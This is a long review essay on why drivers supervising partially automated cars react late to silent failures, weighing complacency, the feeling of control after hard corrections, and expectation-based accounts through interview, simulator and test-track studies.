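For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. Autopilot was Tesla's established Level 2 system for motorways, and FSD Beta was an unfinished Level 2 system that extended automation to city streets. The researchers identified complacency, in the sense of driving with eyes off the road, in 46 respondents' accounts of Autopilot but in none of the accounts of FSD Beta.

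Some drivers' descriptions of using Autopilot are alarming. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Another would take his eyes off the road for a couple of minutes if it was straight and he could see far ahead, and called this "a controlled environment". A third said that using Autopilot was better than being a passenger "because I'm still in control". The last two sound very much like the commuter. They believe that they have chosen the conditions and could step in, though they don't claim that the car is infallible.

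With FSD Beta, the same group described constant tension. One said that he couldn't look away for even half a second, and others compared it to babysitting. Frequent errors seem to have kept them alert, as expected if uneventful use makes drivers complacent. The Delft automation failed in every drive, so it was much more like FSD Beta than like Autopilot. If drivers responded to it in the same way, there should have been little complacency in the Delft simulator.

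The difference between the counts for Autopilot and FSD Beta may reflect the road as much as the software, because city streets demand more attention than motorways whatever is steering. Respondents had also used Autopilot for 27 months on average and FSD Beta for eight, and Tesla had expressly told FSD Beta users not to become complacent. One respondent said he had nodded off "using FSD on long highway drives", although the researchers counted nobody under FSD Beta for fatigued or absent-minded driving.

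In the same interviews, however, 47 people said that Autopilot made them *more* aware of their surroundings because they no longer had to concentrate on keeping the car in its lane. Some of the inattention also predated the automation. One man who answered emails with Autopilot on admitted that he used to read the *Wall Street Journal* on his phone while driving a Honda Civic.

Recent interviews by Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios suggest that the problem extends beyond Tesla enthusiasts. They spoke to 60 Australian drivers whose cars had at least three assistance features and concluded that over-reliance and complacency were common. Drivers described feeling more secure over time and becoming less engaged in driving. However, the features varied widely, and some participants had hardly used theirs. Much of the skill that people described losing was in parking, where they had come to depend on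 cameras and sensors. One man said his wife had struggled to reverse a loan car without a camera, which points to dependence but doesn't show that drivers react late to a silent steering error.

Both sets of interviews rely on what drivers remember and are willing to admit. A long-term study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tracked behaviour more directly. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers in the study made more use of the opportunity to take their hands off the wheel for up to 15 seconds as they became more familiar with partial automation. This supports the first half of the complacency argument, that smooth experience changes what drivers do, but it doesn't show whether they changed because they trusted the car or themselves.

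Other evidence suggests that trust does not always grow with use. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe a 2025 road study of a prototype Level 3 system, in which Metz and colleagues found that repeated use helped drivers understand the system more accurately and made them feel safer, but did not increase their overall trust. The drivers may have become more confident in their own ability to cope. Or they may have learned when they were likely to have to take over, in which case feeling safer was reasonable and not a sign of complacency.

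Two older studies of adaptive cruise control found that drivers using it paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards. A third, by Vollrath and colleagues in 2011, also found delayed reactions in critical conditions, but drivers were no more inclined to take up other tasks. In that experiment, something other than distraction by another task may have caused the delay. The drivers could have been daydreaming, which would still count as complacency, or they could have been slow to move a resting foot.

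### Whether the word explains anything

Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think their field should use the word "complacency" as little as possible. They reviewed the driving literature and concluded that it cannot support using the term to blame and punish drivers, as accident investigators and courts already do. They point out that researchers haven't settled whether complacency is a fault in the person or in the surrounding system. There is no valid measure specific to it, and short laboratory experiments are a poor way to study something that is supposed to develop over a long time. They also found no effective intervention aimed directly at preventing it.

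The lack of a measure of complacency most weakens the explanation of the Delft result. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the failures people missed. If a late or missing reaction is the only sign that someone was complacent, then saying that he reacted late because he was complacent only restates the delay as a character flaw.

The worry about blame has a basis in legal practice. Paula and colleagues explain that experts who reconstruct accidents for legal cases use the reaction times of an ideal, attentive driver, measured in manual driving. If the actual driver took longer, an expert can infer that the driver was inattentive and bears more of the fault. A normal steering reaction to an urgent, surprising event takes about 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

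Paula's team then tested 32 people in a simulator with a Level 2 system that drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend, a behaviour they had copied from road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla. Nobody kept the car in its lane. Steering reaction times ranged from 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. Drivers spent part of the extra time getting their hands back to the wheel, although most of that range would look like inattention if judged by the manual standard.

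The best reply is to keep the concept of complacency without treating it as an accusation against drivers. Researchers can observe monitoring before anything goes wrong by recording how often drivers look at the road and for how long. The trust experiment with 40 drivers did this, and the group that looked less was slower to take over. Its definition of inattention did not depend on the delay that inattention was meant to explain. In the 1993 work, changing how the automation behaved was enough to make people monitor worse, which is a reason to hold designers as well as drivers responsible for complacency.

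This reply is mostly convincing, but it doesn't establish how much monitoring the task required, which we need to know before we can say that a driver monitored too little. Level 2 rules require constant monitoring, but nobody does this literally. Even a careful driver in an ordinary car glances at the mirrors and the speedometer. A driver could divide her attention sensibly and still be looking at the wrong thing when the car makes a mistake. Whether we called her complacent would then depend on how the drive turned out.

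The behavioural measures in the Delft experiment covered steering and the movement of the car but not where drivers looked, so nobody can tell which participants had stopped watching and which watched and chose to wait.

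## The case that late, large corrections create the feeling of control

The complacency explanation holds that feeling in control makes drivers react late. George and colleagues suggest that the late reactions may instead have caused the feeling. A driver who reacts late, for whatever reason, has little time left and has to turn the wheel hard. The car responds unmistakably, and when he rates the drive afterwards, he remembers having made a difference.

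This order fits the timing of the experiment, since drivers gave their ratings after reacting. The explanation also doesn't require drivers to have been inattentive, since one who deliberately waited would also have to make a large correction. But it works best if drivers rated what they had done rather than what they could have done, so that the rating measured their sense of agency.

### How a delay turns into a hard swerve

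An illustrative example shows how quickly the correction grows. (The numbers are not from the Delft simulator.) Suppose the car will reach a motorcyclist in three seconds and has to be 1.5 metres further to the side by then. A constant sideways acceleration *a* moves the car a distance of ½*aτ*² in *τ* seconds. If the conflict is *T* seconds away and the driver takes *t* seconds to react, she has *T* − *t* seconds left, so moving a distance *d* takes an acceleration of

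*a* = 2*d* / (*T* − *t*)²

| Delay before steering | Time left | Sideways acceleration needed | Radius of the curve at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.48 m/s² | 402 m |
| 1 s | 2 s | 0.75 m/s² | 257 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.33 m/s² | 145 m |
| 2 s | 1 s | 3.0 m/s² | 64 m |

Reacting after 2 seconds instead of 0.5 seconds takes about six times the acceleration. Most of the increase comes in the last half second. Waiting from 0.5 to 1 second adds 0.27 m/s², while waiting from 1.5 to 2 seconds adds 1.67 m/s².

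The real correction would grow even faster. The example assumes the car starts out going straight, but the Delft car was steering towards the motorcyclist, so a late driver also had more drift to undo. The formula also leaves the car moving sideways at the end, at 3 metres a second in the last row, so the driver then has to steer back to straighten it.

The first step of the explanation, that late reactions lead to large corrections, is close to simple physics. The second is that the effect of a large correction is easier to see. A driver who swerves at the last moment sees the motorcycle ahead of him and then beside him, while one who nudges the wheel early may never find out whether the car would have hit anyone. If people judge their control by effects they can see, the most watchful drivers will feel the least in control, because they prevent the danger before it becomes visible.

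The Delft simulator probably weakened this effect because it did not move. Participants could not feel an acceleration of 3 m/s², which is almost a third of gravity and would be hard to miss in a real car.

The example also implies that if ratings follow the size of the correction, they should barely change between early and fairly early reactions but rise steeply between late and very late ones. Nobody seems to have tested this. George and colleagues fitted a straight line, which cannot show a change in slope.

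### Whether people overlook their own small actions

The last step, from an obvious effect to a strong feeling of control, is psychological. George and colleagues suggest that sensory attenuation, which makes people feel their own actions less strongly, could make a gentle, early correction feel like almost nothing.

In *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) measured attenuation in people's fingers. Each participant rested the left index finger under a motor-driven lever. At a beep, the participant tapped a sensor just above that finger with the right index finger, and the motor almost instantly tapped the left finger with a force of 2.7 newtons, as if the participant had tapped it through a solid object. About a second later, the motor tapped the left finger again with a force that varied from trial to trial, and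 the participant judged which tap was harder.

When the motor's first tap coincided with the participant's own, it felt 0.71 times as strong as it was, or about 1.9 newtons. When it came half a second late, it felt 0.95 times as strong. Occasionally the experimenters moved the sensor away without telling the participant, so the right finger touched nothing, but the tap on the left finger still felt only 0.73 times as strong as it was. Bays and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the touch and weakens the sensation in advance, since a judgement made afterwards would have taken the missing contact into account.

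This is good evidence that people underestimate the force of their own touch, but it can't yet explain the Delft ratings. To explain them, attenuation would have to hide small actions more than large ones, but Bays and colleagues tested only one strength of self-produced tap.

The Delft team's suggestion requires attenuation to remove something like a fixed amount of force from every push, rather than a fixed proportion. If it removed a fixed proportion, say 29%, pushes of 1 and 4 newtons would feel like 0.71 and 2.84 newtons. The second would still feel four times as strong as the first, so attenuation wouldn't change how strong a large correction feels relative to a small one. If it removed a fixed amount, say 0.7 newtons, the same pushes would feel like 0.3 and 3.3 newtons. The second would then feel eleven times as strong as the first, and the gentle correction would almost disappear.

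Later research leans towards a proportional reduction rather than a fixed subtraction. In a "force matching" task, a motor presses on one of a participant's fingers, and the participant tries to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the other hand. People press too hard, as they would if their own touch felt weak. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* presents a detailed model of this task in which attenuation divides the sensation rather than subtracting from it. In *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas*, 28 people matched forces of six strengths, either by pressing or with a slider, and the difference between the two methods depended on the strength of the force. That counts against a fixed subtraction, which would produce the same difference at every strength. A proportional reduction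 would make the difference vary, but other things could too.

Attenuation of this kind also seems unlikely to extend to steering a car. Bays and colleagues had a second group make the same tapping movements without touching the sensor. The tap on the left finger followed the movement just as regularly, but it didn't feel weaker. The effect seems to depend on expecting one's fingers to meet, and a driver who turns a wheel and watches the road shift has no such expectation.

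Even if attenuation did extend to steering, it might work against the explanation. Bays and colleagues think it may have evolved to make sensations with an outside cause stand out. A driver pushing against the motor in shared control would then notice the motor's pull more than his own push, which seems unlikely to make him feel in control.

### Whether binding can explain a late reaction

Fereday and Buehner (2017), in *Temporal binding and internal clocks*, describe the early experiments on intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its result. Participants watched a fast clock hand, pressed a key and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They then reported where the hand had been at each event, and they placed the key press later and the tone earlier than when either occurred alone.

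In *How voluntary actions modulate time perception*, Wenke and Haggard (2009) tested whether this happens because an internal clock slows down. In one condition, participants pressed a key, which produced a tone 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds later. In the other, a motor pulled the finger down and a tone followed. Participants also received two electric shocks to their fingers. On some trials they judged whether the shocks came at the same time or one after the other, and on others they estimated the time between the movement and the tone.

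After a voluntary key press, the interval seemed shorter, and people were worse at telling the two shocks apart when the shocks came early in it. A slower internal clock could produce both results. If a clock that normally ticks every 50 milliseconds slowed to one tick every 60, a 600-millisecond interval would contain 10 ticks instead of 12, so it would seem shorter, and two shocks in quick succession would be more likely to fall between the same two ticks. Key presses that produced no tone did not make people worse at telling the shocks apart, which suggests that the action has to have an effect.

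Fereday and Buehner doubt that a general internal clock slows down. In four experiments, they asked people to estimate either the interval between a key press and its outcome or the duration of a separate event within it. The interval seemed shorter when the key press had caused the outcome, but the event did not. If a single clock had slowed, both should have seemed shorter.

The Delft team's use of binding has two problems, whoever is right about the clock. George and colleagues suggest that being active adds cognitive load, that this load may cause binding, and that it "might also explain why reaction times are higher". But binding changes how long an interval feels, and the simulator calculated reaction time from the recorded torques, not from the driver's sense of time. Binding also shortens the apparent time between an action and its effect, while reaction time ends when the action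 begins. Cognitive load may well slow drivers down, but that explanation doesn't require binding.

Binding could still matter for the rating. Antusch, Aarts and Custers (2019), in *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency*, had people perform two actions that led to the same neutral tone, and found more binding for the action people performed with a stronger intention. A driver swerving to save a motorcyclist presumably has a stronger intention than one adjusting her line, so the swerve and the car's response might seem closer together in time.

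That would support the Delft explanation only if binding reflects a feeling of control, which is disputed. Fereday and Buehner cite an experiment in which a mechanical cause, involving no human intention, also seemed closer in time to its effect. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* likewise describes binding as occurring whenever cause and effect are linked. On this view, stronger binding after a hard swerve might show only that the driver clearly saw the causal link.

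### Effort, visible effects and success

Studies that ask people whether they caused something, or how much control they had, are more useful here because the Delft drivers answered the same sort of question.

Minohara, Wen and colleagues (2016) tested physical effort in *Strength of Intentional Effort Enhances the Sense of Agency*. They had 25 students press buttons that looked the same but needed a force of 0.10, 0.65 or 2.70 newtons. Pressing a button made a square on a screen jump upwards after a delay of 0.1 to 1 second. The students knew that the computer would sometimes interfere, and after each trial they reported whether they had caused the jump as intended.

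The paper's title suggests a clearer result than the team found. The hardest button took 27 times as much force to press as the softest, but the students said they had caused the jump more often with more effort only when it came 0.7 seconds after the press. At that delay they were unsure, and said yes in about 30 to 40% of trials. Effort made no significant difference at the other six delays. The one positive result could be a fluke, but the team had predicted that effort would matter most when the cause was unclear. The hardest button also pressed back harder on the finger, so the students may have been responding to a stronger touch rather than to their effort.

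If this result carries over to driving, hard steering should raise ratings mainly when drivers can't tell who moved the car. That condition fits shared control much better than traded control. The Delft slope combines both modes, so it is unclear whether late reactions and feeling in control were more strongly related under shared control.

Mental effort might also add to the feeling of control, since a late correction demands concentration. *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency* compared conditions meant to differ in effort, but participants reported the same effort in them, so the study doesn't help to answer this question.

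Larger visible effects don't reliably make people feel more in control either. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, researchers varied how fast a cursor moved and how much of its movement the participant controlled. The participant's share of control accounted for most of the variation in sense of agency, and speed had no clear overall effect. When participants had full control, however, they felt less agency at a quarter of the cursor's normal speed than at half or full speed. So people may discount an action whose effect is very small, as the Delft explanation requires, but their share of control seems to matter far more.

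There is better evidence that success raises the feeling of control. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot past obstacles to a target that kept changing unpredictably between white and blue. An attempt counted as a success if the target was white when the dot reached it, and as a failure if it was blue. Although the colour was a matter of luck and the steering was almost identical in both cases, people reported having had more control over the dot after a success. They seem to have revised their view of the whole attempt once they knew how it had ended.

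This fits the Delft procedure well, since participants also gave their ratings at the end. It agrees with *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), which found that better performance went with a stronger sense of agency in the dot game where the computer ignored players' mistakes. But success alone doesn't explain why *later* reactions went with higher ratings, because a driver who corrects the car early also gets past the motorcyclist, and more safely. If some late reactions ended in collisions, those failures should have pushed the relationship in the opposite direction. The explanation works only if a narrow escape feels like a bigger success than a comfortable one. That is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

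The feeling of control may also depend on how easily a driver can choose what to do. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review evidence that people feel more agency when an action is easy to select. Early in the car's drift, a driver has to decide whether anything is wrong and whether to nudge the wheel or wait. A second later the right action is obvious, so he might feel more in control after reacting late, even if he had to steer hard. But the same review describes an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more actions to choose from, and a driver has more options early in the drift. Laboratory findings about agency can therefore support the prediction that late reactions feel more controlled, or the opposite prediction.

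### Signs of large corrections in the Delft data

If large corrections produced the higher ratings, they should also have affected the other measurements. The most promising sign is that, in shared control, more conflict at the wheel went with higher ratings of control (slope 0.39). The team calculated conflict as the product of the two opposing torques, so a driver who swerved hard against a strong pull from the motor would have produced a lot of it.

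Ratings of responsibility also partly support this explanation. In shared control, drivers felt more responsible when they reacted later (0.18, p = 0.04), and in traded control they felt more responsible when their peak torque was higher (0.235, p = 0.04). George and colleagues tentatively suggest that drivers notice larger or later interventions more.

However, all of these results come from the exploratory search, which covered 126 slopes (seven ratings by nine behavioural measures, with a separate model for each mode). About six of these would have p values below 0.05 by chance alone. One of the other slopes also fits this explanation poorly, since in traded control drivers felt *less* responsible after more conflict (−0.27, p = 0.03).

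Maximum steering torque is a more natural measure of correction size, and it had no detectable relation with ratings of control (0.038). This counts against the explanation whether the team tested torque and reaction time together or separately. If late reactions raised ratings only by forcing drivers to steer harder, a model containing both reaction time and a good measure of steering force would have shown a relation for steering force and little for reaction time. Instead, reaction time kept its slope and torque had almost none. If the team tested the measures separately, reaction time could not have masked a relation between torque and ratings, yet none was detected.

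A late swerve makes the car move more abruptly, which increases jerk, but drivers felt, if anything, less in control after abrupt drives. The comments after the experiment also include "control overshoots" among the things that reduced the feeling of control, and a driver who swerves at the last moment is more likely to overshoot.

Ratings also fell as the car strayed further from the recorded path (−0.19), but distance from the path is a poor measure of how hard someone steered. In the example above, every driver moves the car 1.5 metres, while the acceleration varies sixfold. A driver who reacts late also stays on the faulty path for longer, which could reduce the average distance from it. The negative slope is therefore evidence mainly against a version of the explanation in which drivers feel in control because they moved the car a long way.

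George and colleagues rejected complacency because drivers felt more in control in the steering mode with the faster reactions. But drivers also pushed less hard in that mode, so by the same standard the team should reject its own explanation that large corrections create the feeling of control. The comparison should not rule out either explanation, because the two modes differed in much more than reaction time, and a general preference for shared control could hide the effect of a large correction within each mode.

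### Why whole-drive measurements can't settle it

The torque, conflict, jerk and path measurements cover the whole drive, but the explanation concerns only a few seconds of it, so a participant's hardest push may have had nothing to do with the motorcyclist.

As a rough calculation, suppose the force used in the rescue predicted ratings with a slope of 0.24, but the peak torque of the whole drive correlated at only 0.4 with that force. If peak torque had no other connection with the ratings, its slope would be about 0.4 × 0.24, or 0.10. That is well within the 95% interval for the torque result, which reaches about 0.21. So an effect as large as the one the team was trying to explain could have gone undetected in the Delft data.

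Averages over the drive have the same problem. The path measure is the root mean square distance from the recorded path. A rescue that holds the car 1.5 metres off the path for three seconds adds less to it than driving 30 centimetres to one side for the other 100 seconds. The measure can therefore reflect a driver's preferred lane position more than the rescue. The conflict result is just as ambiguous, because a participant who steered gently against the motor along the whole road could build up as much conflict as one who steered hard against it briefly beside the motorcycle.

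Because of this weakness, the torque result doesn't count against the explanation, but the conflict result doesn't support it either. George and colleagues themselves say that measures taken over a whole drive are too coarse to capture particular moments of interaction between driver and car, and they recommend looking at events such as a mismatch in torque.

The study's data and analysis scripts are public, so other researchers may be able to measure the steering during the failure alone. If how hard drivers steered predicted their ratings of control better than reaction time did, the explanation would become much more credible. Even then, drivers who reacted late would also have had to steer harder and would have watched the danger grow for longer, so separating these influences would take a new experiment.

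## The case that expectation and the unfolding danger set the delay

A driver can react late without being careless. She may have seen the problem and assumed the car would deal with it, or there may have been little to see yet. On this view, the delay depends on what she expects and how the danger develops, not on how much control she feels she has, so her rating of control has to be explained separately.

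### Crashing with eyes on the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each participant spent about 30 minutes supervising a car that followed a lead car, mostly at 70 km/h, and steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The lead car then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach the object.

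In the first experiment, the participant's car braked by itself. Only six of the 30 drivers steered away, one of them before the braking began. In the other two experiments, the car did nothing, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

Many of these drivers had supervised the system in the way designers usually ask. Reminders kept their eyes on the road for most of the drive. In the third experiment, the 60 participants were also taught that the system did not detect objects on the road. Nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off.

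Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the car to act and it doesn't. One participant who hit the bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation 6.24 on average, and the others rated it 3.84.

However, the participants gave these ratings after the event, and someone who had just driven into a rubbish bag may have cited trust in the car to excuse the collision. The 28% is also a poor guide to real roads, because a safety driver sat in the back, the obstacles were soft, and some participants said afterwards that hitting them would probably not have been dangerous.

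### Noticing early and steering late

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the videos of the 76 drivers whose cars had not braked. It breaks their reactions into steps, recording when each driver first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel and began to steer. It is not a replication, because the drivers are the same. Drivers could briefly see the object from a crest about 11 seconds away, before the lead car hid it again.

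| Median time before reaching the object | High-trust drivers (46) | Low-trust drivers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Hands reach the wheel (drivers with hands off) | 1.23 s | 2.40 s |
| Steering begins | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |

Both groups seem to have noticed something odd at about the same time, but the trusting drivers steered 0.8 seconds later. A car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. Their delay mostly came after noticing, when they had to decide whether to act.

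The type of object gives a second reason to separate noticing from acting. Drivers approaching the inflatable car looked surprised two seconds sooner than those approaching the bag, presumably because the car was bigger, but they did not steer detectably sooner. Requiring hands on the wheel made no clear difference to when drivers steered either. They began steering a median of 1.31 seconds before the object with the requirement and 1.58 seconds before it without.

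Attention still mattered. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, but so were 25 who avoided the object, so trust alone doesn't explain who crashed. Among the trusting drivers, those who crashed tended to look surprised later than those who avoided the object, although the difference (p = 0.028) was not significant at the researchers' corrected threshold of 0.01. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead throughout the half hour. Reduced monitoring and a mistaken expectation may well have acted together.

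The finding about hands may not apply to every kind of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers intervened more successfully when the system required them to hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road, possibly because a driver holding the wheel can resist a sudden wrong turn by reflex. The driver has no such turn to resist when the car continues straight towards an obstacle. The Delft failure was a steering error, so hand position could have mattered more there than on the Swedish track.

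### Changing what drivers expect

If drivers crashed because they expected the car to act, they should crash less when they know that it won't. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the inflatable-car encounter with 48 different drivers. Thirty-three used a simulated system that needed no supervision and issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the object. The other 15 had only adaptive cruise control and steered for themselves. None of the 48 crashed, whereas 8 of the 30 drivers who met the same inflatable car while using the near-perfect assisted system did.

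Drivers who received the early request braked soonest, some of them before the lead car had revealed the object. Those who received the late request responded slightly later than the drivers with cruise control. The requests came before the hazard appeared, so drivers had time to stop what they were doing, find the wheel and switch the automation off. *Automation aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a smaller track experiment. Its 17 drivers received a request five to seven seconds before roadworks came into view. They steered at least as early as in manual driving, though they drove slightly faster and accelerated harder.

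The drivers with cruise control are the most informative group because they avoided the object without a takeover request. They had no reason to expect the car to steer around it. If they had been as likely to crash as the drivers with near-perfect assistance, the chance of all eight crashes falling among those 30 drivers would have been about 3%. But these were separate experiments, and the cruise-control drivers were already steering, so expectation was not the only difference between the groups.

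A simulator experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues describe comes closer to isolating expectation. It compared adaptive cruise control with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning, its users braked later than users of ordinary cruise control. Both systems had been controlling the speed, so neither group had been using the accelerator. The main difference was that only the adaptive cruise control users had reason to expect their car to brake by itself.

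Telling drivers about a limitation does not necessarily change what they expect while driving, as the lesson before the third Swedish experiment showed. Experiencing one failure may not change it enough either. In the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane, and 15 minutes later 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the rubbish bag. Drivers may react sooner when they can recognise the kind of failure that is coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to identify predictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those failures than in unpredictable ones. They also changed how they watched the road, so expectation may affect reactions partly through monitoring.

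### When there is something to react to

Even a driver who expects nothing from the car needs a reason to act. As an object gets closer, its image grows on the driver's retina, an effect that researchers call looming. An object of width *w* at distance *d* fills a visual angle of about *w*/*d*. If the driver closes on it at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv*/*d*². Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives

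(*wv*/*d*²) / (*w*/*d*) = *v*/*d* = 1 / time to collision

A driver can therefore see how urgent the situation is without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. Researchers call this quantity inverse time to collision. A value of 0.2 per second means five seconds are left.

Markkula, Engström and Lodin (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, studied recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes from everyday driving. Drivers of cars, lorries and buses all reacted faster in more urgent situations. Most responded within a second of the inverse time to collision reaching about 0.2. Markkula and colleagues argue that braking is a fairly quick reaction to the looming that builds up after the moment a researcher marks as the start of the hazard, rather than a slow reaction to that moment itself.

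A long reaction time can therefore reflect a slowly developing danger rather than an inattentive driver. Suppose two equally alert drivers each start 60 metres behind a slower car. One closes on it at 10 metres a second and is five seconds from a collision after one second. The other closes at 3 metres a second and is five seconds from a collision only after 15 seconds. If both brake half a second after reaching that point, their reaction times, measured from the start, are 1.5 and 15.5 seconds.

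Response times to takeover requests also depend on the situation. *It's about time!* cites a review in which drivers took over about 0.27 seconds later for each extra second of time budget. *Automation aftereffects* reports that average takeover times in the 129 experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Different tasks and signals account for some of that range, but people also seem to respond more slowly when they have more time.

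In *Coming back into the loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) examined whether drivers respond later to a danger when they have been cut off from the road. They had 75 people use automated driving in a motion-based simulator and hid the road from some of them with artificial fog. The fog then cleared and an alert prompted them to check the traffic. In the critical events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later.

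Drivers with a clear view took 3.70 seconds on average to switch off the automation, while those in heavy fog took 4.53 seconds. But all groups began to avoid the car ahead at about the same time, after 4.7 to 5.1 seconds on average. The drivers in fog had caught up, perhaps because they had three seconds to look around before anything dangerous happened. Attention may therefore still matter when a danger is already developing.

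Every driver who crashed began to avoid the car less than about 3.3 seconds before the projected collision (an inverse time to collision above about 0.3). Others who started equally late avoided a crash by steering instead of only braking. All the crashes happened in the first of each driver's two critical events, which suggests that drivers can learn quickly when the same kind of danger returns.

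The Delft experiment timed reactions from the moment the automation's torque began to change, the sort of starting point Markkula and colleagues criticise. If the car approached the motorcyclist more gently in some drives, that could have both delayed participants' steering and left them feeling in control.

The lack of a relation between control ratings and minimum time to collision does not rule out this explanation. If drivers always steer when the urgency reaches about the same level, gentle and abrupt encounters can end with similar minimum times to collision. But the car's speed and path were set in advance, so the encounters may have been too alike for this explanation to account for much. The public recordings could show how much they varied. Participants could also see more than looming from straight ahead, because the car was steering towards the motorcyclist and the gap to the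 side was shrinking.

### How evidence adds up to an action

One simple rule based on looming is that the driver acts once urgency reaches a fixed level. In evidence accumulation models, the driver instead adds up signs of danger over time and acts when the total crosses a threshold. A weak sign that lasts can therefore have the same effect as a strong one that has just appeared.

A stripped-down version shows how a belief about the car can delay the crossing. Suppose an obstacle appears *T* seconds ahead and the driver adds up its inverse time to collision, multiplied by a gain *g* that represents how seriously she takes each sign. After *t* seconds, the total is

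*g* × ln(*T* / (*T* − *t*))

If she acts when the total reaches a threshold *B*, the time she has left is *T* × e^(−*B*/*g*). The table uses *T* = 3 seconds and *B* = 0.5.

| How the driver treats the signs of danger | Time left when she acts |
|---|---|
| Counts all of them (*g* = 1) | 1.8 s |
| Gives each one half the weight (*g* = 0.5) | 1.1 s |
| Ignores urgency up to 0.5 per second, expecting the car to handle it, and counts only the excess | 0.6 s |

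All three drivers are watching the same obstacle. The second needs more time to become convinced. The third treats the early looming as normal, because a working system also gets fairly close before it brakes. (These settings are illustrative. The first two rows come close to the medians from the Swedish track, but other settings would not, so the match does not support the model.)

Pipkorn and colleagues offer both of these ideas as possible reasons why trusting drivers steer late. They base the second on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and responds to errors in those predictions. A driver who predicts that the car will brake sees no error until it fails to do so. Either idea would explain a delay, so average reaction times cannot distinguish them. An experimenter could try to do so by varying how quickly the danger grows. A driver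 who disregards low urgency should ignore a slow approach for a long time, while one who only gives it less weight should still be moving towards a decision.

A takeover request tells the driver that she has to act. In *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, Dinparastdjadid (2020) modelled simulator drivers with time budgets of three, six and nine seconds. In this model, drivers need less evidence to act as time passes. The model predicts both when they take over and whether they steer or brake. In a silent failure, no request starts a countdown, so a driver who thinks all is well has no obvious reason to act on weaker evidence.

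A more recent model, from *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), starts later in the process. It simulates drivers who misjudge distances, are especially averse to looming objects, and act with a lag after making a decision. The model estimates these limits from what a driver does and updates them as the takeover proceeds. In a study with 41 people, it anticipated hazardous takeovers earlier than models that did not adapt. It predicts that a driver with a longer lag will take longer to correct the car after the handover. But it does not predict how long a supervisor will take to decide to step in, which is the delay that matters in the Delft experiment.

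A driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, fits the accumulation account reasonably well. Drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time to collision, with Level 2 automation than in manual driving. The time at which they first looked at the hazard differed for only one kind of event, and that difference may be a false positive, according to the paper. So drivers seem to have seen the hazards about as early in both modes but taken longer to act with automation. Some of that extra time may have gone into moving their hands back to the wheel. The 2025 Macquarie study found a similar delay, but without gaze results we can't tell whether those drivers noticed late or decided late.

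### Waiting on purpose

Drivers may also see a danger, doubt that the car will handle it, and still wait to intervene. This can be reasonable if they are sure they can correct the car in time.

Suppose a car swings out and its driver thinks there is an 80% chance that it is overtaking normally. Steering at once carries a penalty of one unit, for the effort. Waiting half a second carries no penalty if the car is overtaking normally, but three units if it is making an error, because the correction will be harder. The average penalty for waiting is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units, which is less than one, so she waits. A less confident driver who sees the same 80% chance might fear losing control in the harder correction and set that penalty at 20 units. Waiting would then carry an average penalty of four units, so he steers immediately.

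This would produce the Delft result directly, because drivers who felt more able to correct the car could wait longer before doing so. Perceived control would then still influence the delay, but through a decision to wait rather than poor monitoring.

This explanation also fits the Delft drives better than a simple expectation that the car would cope. The automation failed in every drive, so participants soon had little reason to trust it near a motorcyclist. But the car also had to overtake other vehicles, and the start of its faulty manoeuvre may have looked like the start of another overtake. Participants would have been able to tell the two apart after a short wait.

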